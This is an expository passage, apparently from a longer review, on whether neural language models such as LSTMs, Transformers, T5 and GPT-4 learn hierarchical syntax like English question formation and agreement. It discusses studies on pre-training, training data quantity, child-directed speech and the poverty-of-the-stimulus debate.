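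The 2020 result is weaker support for innate grammar than it may seem, because the successful network was given the correct parse of every sentence, which children have to work out for themselves. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that children might find the phrases through intonation or meaning, neither of which was available to the networks. Children also learn a whole language at once, so they could learn from other constructions that the language is hierarchical. As a first test of this, the researchers trained a GRU on both tasks but gave it clear evidence for the hierarchical rule in only one. That evidence barely changed how it handled the other task. Transfer did occur in one version of the experiment, but they thought it came from agreement in the copied sentences.

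### Pre-training and longer training

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave the networks much more language to learn from by using T5 and BART, two Transformers already pre-trained on a large body of general text. They then trained them on ambiguous examples like those in the 2020 study and added a passive task. For *Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail*, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, which gives *Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns*. The linear rule moves the second noun phrase, which gives *My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses*.

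| Model | Pre-training | English questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Transformer | No | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| T5 | Yes | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BART | Yes | 0.96 | 1.00 |

T5 and BART were also much larger than the networks without pre-training. To check whether size explained the difference, Mueller and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones and trained them on the question task again. The best scores at any point were 0.48 for T5 and 0.40 for BART, so most of the hierarchical preference came from pre-training. A multilingual version of BART was less reliable than the other pre-trained models, averaging only 0.59 on English questions.

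This result contradicts the 2020 conclusion, since neither T5 nor BART has trees built in. It less clearly answers Chomsky, because the pre-training text may have contained the evidence he assumed was missing. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from the training text of multilingual T5 for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, all compatible with MOVE-FIRST. From this they estimated that the model's entire English training text contained about two pairs that could have revealed the right rule.

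But a question like *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* is evidence for the hierarchical rule even without the matching statement, and the search did not count such questions. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen the relevant structures. The study is good evidence that a network can acquire a hierarchical preference from text, but not that it can do so without direct evidence.

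Pre-training was not necessary either. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers from scratch on the question and tense tasks and continued training long after the networks had mastered the familiar sentence types. Earlier researchers had usually stopped at that point. On data where earlier studies had found less than 20% accuracy on the withheld type, average accuracy eventually reached 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. This late improvement, which Murty and colleagues call "structural grokking", was most common in networks of intermediate depth.

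They blamed the earlier failures mainly on stopping training too soon, but the training objective probably mattered too. Their networks were language models, which learn to predict the words of both the original sentence and the question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), by Ahuja and colleagues, compared five training objectives on this kind of ambiguous data. *Sometimes I am a Tree*, by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), reports that only language modeling led to hierarchical generalization in that comparison.

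Qin and colleagues traced the preference to center-embedded sentences in the training data, such as *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, where a relative clause interrupts the main clause. To predict *does*, a language model has to connect it to *unicorn* across that clause. The question data included such sentences only as statements to copy. When Qin and colleagues removed them, the networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions in all 50 training runs. The networks strongly favored that rule when center-embedded sentences were the only statements to copy.

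The seemingly ambiguous data therefore contained indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule. The networks learned from statements that the language was hierarchical and extended this to questions, without a built-in hierarchical constraint. This challenges Chomsky more directly than the pre-training result does, because here the researchers controlled the data and knew it contained no questions that revealed the rule.

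However, the outcome was often unstable. When Qin and colleagues mixed center-embedded statements with simpler ones, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100% on the withheld questions, while others settled on the linear rule and scored 0%. A third group fluctuated between the two throughout training. All the runs scored perfectly on familiar sentence types, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

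The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct structures, networks memorized those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. Training was unstable with five to 20 structures, and networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

This instability is a serious difference between the networks and children, who by Chomsky's account all arrive at the same rule. The experiments also used a vocabulary of only 72 words, far less varied than real speech. They show that indirect evidence can be enough for a network to learn the rule, but not that children learn it this way.

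### Shortcuts in pre-trained models

A model that has learned about structure may still not use it in a new task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In the standard training set, when all the words of one sentence also appeared in the other, the answer was usually "yes" (2,158 examples against 261). The researchers built a test set, HANS, in which answering "yes" based on this shortcut is often wrong. For example, *The doctor was paid by the actor* does not imply *The doctor paid the actor*. Where the shortcut failed, BERT and three other models were mostly less than 10% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object swapped places, although it had done well on verb agreement. Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set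 largely fixed the problem, which suggests that it came more from the training examples than from the models' capacity.

Larger language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), Mueller, Webson and colleagues gave models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families up to eight ambiguous examples of the question or tense task. Most models learned to handle the sentence types in the examples, but their accuracy on the withheld type varied widely.

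Model size did not explain the differences. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with additional training on program code, did better on questions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Other models trained on a lot of code also tended to do well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code, with its nested blocks, may help models learn hierarchical structure. But the commercial models also differed in many other ways, and their developers had published little about them.

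GPT-4 reached 97% on the withheld questions when each example in the prompt came with Python-style code that identified the main subject, verb and object. The examples showed the model how to analyze the sentence, so the score doesn't show that it would find this analysis on its own. For most models, adding such explanations improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on the withheld type.

On questions, models tended to move whichever auxiliary was not negative, and most of their mistakes did not come from MOVE-FIRST. They correctly moved *has* in *The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak*, but also moved *has* when the two auxiliaries were swapped. Mueller and colleagues think this is because questions more often begin with affirmative verbs. On the tense task, most errors did come from making the verb agree with the most recent noun.

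It is hard to draw conclusions about syntax from these errors, because a model may represent a sentence's structure correctly and still infer the wrong rule from the examples. The models are also several generations old. On HANS, GPT-4 largely avoided the simplest word-overlap shortcut, with 94% accuracy on cases where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. But it was right only about half the time on cases like *The senator near the lawyer danced*, which contains the words *the lawyer danced* without implying that the lawyer danced.

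### Transfer between languages

If a network learns a general preference for hierarchical rules, evidence from one language should affect how it learns another. In a 2022 study, Mueller and colleagues trained multilingual T5 to form questions in English and then tested it in German. It almost always put the correct auxiliary at the front but usually left a copy in the original position. However, the model had already seen a lot of German in pre-training, so it could have learned the structure of German sentences then.

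In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) controlled the evidence in both languages. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text in a first language, then on English text. They removed English sentences that were deeply nested or had another noun between subject and verb, so the remaining text was mostly compatible with the most-recent-noun rule. Only half of the models had seen revealing sentences in the first language, so the difference between the two groups on English agreement measures how much that evidence carried over. The researchers also varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the two languages shared in the model's vocabulary. The table gives the gain in percentage points on a set of artificial minimal pairs, averaged over three training runs.

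| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The gains from other languages were small, and even models that had seen revealing sentences in English reached only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, with naturally occurring sentences, only the gain from English to English was statistically reliable.

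The most informative row is English with no shared tokens, where the second language was English again, with the same grammar but a new identity for every token. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, and sharing just 1,000 tokens brought it back. The models' knowledge of structure seems to have been closely tied to particular words. But Yamaguchi and colleagues froze most of the network during the second stage. Transfer may work differently in ordinary multilingual training, which updates all the weights and usually mixes the languages from the start.

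## How much and what kind of training data syntax requires

The best language models still made many agreement errors, and an obvious remedy was to train larger networks on more text. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, measured how much this helped. They trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia, using five network sizes (100 to 1,600 units per layer), five amounts of text (2 to 80 million words) and five samples of each amount. They then tested agreement in the Marvin and Linzen constructions, using only common verbs such as *is* and *has* so that every network would have learned both the singular and plural forms.

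Accuracy improved as layers grew to 400 units, but not beyond that. With more training text, accuracy clearly rose between 2 and 10 million words and between 20 and 40 million, but not between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million. Ten million words were enough for over 99% accuracy when the verb directly followed its subject. With object relative clauses, accuracy reached about 80% at best, and about 70% when the clause lacked *that*.

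The networks also had trouble with *The authors laugh and have books*, which has no attractor. The larger networks did better on *The authors know many different languages and have books* than on this shorter sentence, although its second verb is further from the subject. Someone who knows the rule should find the shorter sentence at least as easy.

### The 2019 forecast

Van Schijndel's team then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every later doubling of the text would remove the same share of errors as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words. If that share is r, an error rate of e would fall to e × (1 − r)^k after k doublings.

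Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on 80 million words gets 30% of the items wrong, and each doubling of the training data removes a tenth of its errors. Seven doublings, to about 10 billion words, would bring the error rate down to 14%, close to that of people on several of these constructions. If each doubling removed a fifth of the errors, four doublings would be enough, or about 1.3 billion words. The forecast depends heavily on the share of errors each doubling removes. Van Schijndel and colleagues used the largest gain they had seen beyond 10 million words, which favored the networks, but that gain came from a single increase in training data.

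They estimated that the LSTMs would need over 10 billion words of training data to match people on any of the constructions where they still fell short. For most of these constructions, 99.99% accuracy would take trillions of words, which the researchers considered impractical. They doubted that Transformers would do much better, because GPT and BERT, trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words, did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement tests. They suggested that learning syntax from realistic amounts of text might require built-in syntactic structure or explicit grammatical training.

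Later tests soon contradicted the doubts about Transformers. In Newman and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL was more accurate than people across prepositional phrases and object relative clauses, at least with the usual verbs. According to Linzen and Baroni, GPT-2 was trained on 8 billion words. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) trained Transformers with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on only 100 million words. These models averaged 76.7% on BLiMP, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-2, which had about 80 times as much training text. They also beat the 2018 LSTM, which was trained on about the same amount of text as they were.

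None of this tests the forecast directly, because the forecast was about LSTMs. But developers now train Transformers on trillions of words, so the amount of data that seemed impractical in 2019 is now common.

### A child's amount of language

A model may match people after reading billions of words but not after reading only as many as a child hears. Leong and Linzen cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. Linzen and Baroni cite an older estimate of at most 10 million a year.

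Linzen argued for human-scale training data in *How can we accelerate progress towards human-like linguistic generalization?* (2020). According to the summary in Mueller and Linzen's *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (2023), standard evaluations ignore how much text a model has learned from, so they favor designs that learn well from vast amounts of text, which may be the wrong designs for modeling people.

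The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, puts this idea into practice. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Linzen co-wrote the report on the first round. Citing that report, *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) states that language models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance.

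### Speech to children

Children also hear a different kind of language. Sentences in Wikipedia average 25 words, while those in the North American part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, average five. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and Transformers on 8.5 million words that adults had said to children. They used yes/no questions to test whether the networks had learned the hierarchical rule or the linear one.

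In their first experiment, the networks learned only to predict the next word. The researchers then compared the probabilities of six possible questions for each statement. For *The dog who has seen a boy did try*, the correct question is *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?* The networks most often preferred questions like *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?*, which copies the statement's first auxiliary to the front but drops the main one. The two questions differ only in their first word, so the networks failed to connect that word with the form of *try*. They chose a question consistent with a fully hierarchical rule only 26% to 27% of the time.

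In the second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs based on real speech. They almost always chose the right first word for new questions of the same kind. When the two rules gave different answers, the networks followed the linear rule more often. Their choices also depended on the auxiliaries involved, and with some pairs they usually moved the same one wherever it stood. Training them first on next-word prediction helped the LSTMs slightly but made the Transformers worse.

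Mueller and Linzen got a much more favorable result with 5 million words of speech to children. They pre-trained Transformers based on T5 on different kinds of text, then trained them on ambiguous questions. The table shows how often their main design put the correct auxiliary first on the revealing test sentences.

| Pre-training text | Words | Correct auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
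| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

When trained on Wikipedia, the model exceeded 50% accuracy only with a billion words. Mueller and Linzen suggest that child-directed speech is easier to learn from because the same words recur in many contexts and short sentences often have an unambiguous structure. Simplicity is probably not the only factor, since the model did worse with 100 million words of Wikipedia than with 10 million. Adding child-directed speech to the web text did not help either.

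They also compared versions of T5 that differed in one dimension at a time, all pre-trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Removing layers hurt accuracy far more than making them narrower, possibly because successive layers can combine words into phrases and then phrases into larger phrases.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results.

| | Yedetore and colleagues | Mueller and Linzen |
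|---|---|---|
| First training task | Predict the next word | Fill in missing stretches of text |
| Network | LSTM with 2 layers or Transformer with 4 | Transformer with 8 layers for reading and 8 for writing |
| Question training | 10,870 pairs based on real speech | 100,000 artificial examples |

Depth accounts for some of the gap. When Mueller and Linzen reduced their network to two encoder layers and two decoder layers, accuracy fell from 73% to 49%.

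The training on questions probably matters more. Mueller and Linzen's networks learned from artificial sentences much like those in the test. Yedetore's networks learned from real speech but were tested on artificial sentences. They seldom produced a completely correct question even when both rules gave the same answer, so the unfamiliar sentences were evidently part of the difficulty. But artificial examples are not enough by themselves, since Transformers without pre-training scored only 7% on them in the 2022 study.

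Mueller and Linzen also chose the length of pre-training at which the models trained on speech to children did best on the syntax tests, then trained the Wikipedia models for the same number of steps. This may have exaggerated the advantage of speech to children. Even a score of 73% is well below that of a speaker who applies the rule every time.

### Changing what the text teaches

Comparing whole corpora doesn't show which sentences make the difference, so Leong and Linzen edited a corpus to investigate. English speakers accept *The meeting lasted one hour* but reject *One hour was lasted by the meeting*. They can't be rejecting the second sentence only because they have never heard it, since they accept *The editor was defenestrated by the writer* without having heard that either.

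Linguists have proposed two kinds of indirect evidence that learners might use to work out which verbs have no passive. One is frequency, since a verb that is common in the active but almost never appears in the passive probably has no passive. The other is meaning, since a verb may lack a passive if its subject doesn't act on its object. The boy acts on the cup in *The cup was dropped by a boy*, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't act on the hour.

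Leong and Linzen had people rate active and passive sentences on a 100-point scale. Ratings fell by 62 points in the passive for verbs like *last*, and by 9 for verbs like *drop*. For the models, they measured how much the logarithm of a sentence's probability fell in the passive. Across 28 verbs, the models' drops had a correlation of 0.91 with people's, compared with 0.68 for a model based on counts of three-word sequences. The correlation was only 0.42 on an older set of 475 verbs with less consistent human ratings.

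To test the effect of frequency, they made *drop* as rare in the passive as *last*, keeping 3,253 of its 3,279 active uses and 18 of its 1,146 passive uses. They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each edited corpus. For every pair, the edited verb's loss of acceptability from active to passive grew by 2 to 4 points on the logarithmic scale, but the verb usually remained more acceptable in the passive than the one it imitated. Frequency therefore has a causal effect but does not account for the whole difference between the verbs.

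To test meaning, they put verbs like *last* into active sentences written for verbs like *drop*, so that, for example, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. When they replaced 70% of the active sentences in which a verb had an object, its passive drop shrank by 2.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for verbs they left unchanged. The drop shrank consistently for *cost* and *resemble* but not for *last*. Most uses of *last* have no object, so the edit changed only 9% of them.

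The final experiment added a made-up verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences. The more often the verb appeared in the active, the less acceptable the models rated its passive, which again supports the frequency explanation. Leong and Linzen also count this experiment as support for the meaning explanation, but the effect was barely significant and the opposite of what that explanation predicts. The passive's acceptability fell more when the verb had appeared in sentences where someone does something to someone or something. The evidence for meaning is therefore mixed.

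Hu and colleagues kept the English text the same and varied what the model trained on before it. They trained Transformers with 160 million parameters on strings of symbols, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table gives the models' average surprisal on new web text, calculated with natural logarithms. Lower surprisal is better.

| First training | Example | Surprisal | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
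| None | | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Other web text | | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Random binary strings | | 3.810 | 71.2% |
| Copied sequences | 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Nested brackets, one type | ((())) | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| Nested brackets, many types | ([{}]) | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Brackets that may cross | ([{])} | 3.741 | 71.8% |

Hu and colleagues predicted that the best symbol language would contain hierarchical dependencies and be easy for Transformers to extend to longer strings. A language of brackets that may cross fits this description, because a network can check it by counting each type of bracket separately. If the brackets are of many types and must be strictly nested, the network has to match each closing bracket to the right opening one. The two languages were almost equally useful, but the one with crossing brackets took half as much training.

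In a larger test, a model with a billion parameters that was trained first on crossing brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total than an ordinary model to predict English equally well (1.10 billion rather than 1.63 billion). Too much bracket training made the smaller models worse at English.

The smaller models also reused what they had learned from the brackets when processing English. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) that mattered most for the brackets. After the English training, a model with only those heads working did better on both English prediction and BLiMP than a model with only a random half working.

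This is good evidence that structure can transfer without shared words. Yamaguchi and colleagues had found almost no such transfer, but they had frozen most of the network. The evidence that crossing brackets improve grammar is weaker. In the smaller models, they raised the BLiMP score by only 0.8 points, less than the score typically varied between training runs without them.

### From models to children

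Every network has inductive biases, so no experiment of this kind can show that data alone are enough to learn syntax. Some linguists believe children are born with an operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a phrase and can then join that phrase to something else. Linzen and Baroni conclude only that if a network not restricted to such operations handles syntax as people do, then learning syntax does not require that innate restriction. The network's design, such as its use of attention, may still be essential.

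Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, applied this reasoning to phrases like *two fluffy dogs*. People who learn an invented language from examples with only one modifier per noun tend to put the adjective closer to the noun when they later combine an adjective and a number. The researchers removed every phrase with more than one such modifier from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and trained Transformers on the rest. The models still preferred the normal English order in 70% to 76% of test pairs. But their preference was weakest for phrases like *these fluffy dogs*, where people's preference is typically strongest, so the models may have reached theirs in a different way.

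A model's failure is harder to interpret. Yedetore and colleagues acknowledge that another general-purpose learner might succeed where theirs failed, but they think a hierarchical bias is more likely to be necessary. Mueller and Linzen's result weakens that inference. Children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, whereas the networks had only transcripts.

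Other linguists object to treating language models as theories of human language. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), Roni Katzir argues that the models do not properly distinguish ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones, and do not explain why human languages share the properties they do. Li and Kim's finding that models represent grammaticality separately from probability is a partial answer to the first objection, but models' success at learning English does little to address the second.

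Experiments also suggest that people's knowledge of syntax is more abstract than language models'. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models a made-up verb, *blorked*, using only active sentences. In one experiment, its subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People had no reliable difficulty placing the nouns correctly in passive sentences, but every model became less accurate. The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a meaning like that of an existing verb. However, the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

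These results count against the claim that language models represent syntax as people do. They weaken Linzen and Baroni's argument less, because it requires only a learner that lacks the proposed innate constraint and receives no more evidence than a child. Leong and Linzen claim less for their own models, treating their results as hypotheses to test on people. Frequency affected their models more than meaning did, but they think meaning could matter more for children, who learn what verbs mean by seeing and doing things.
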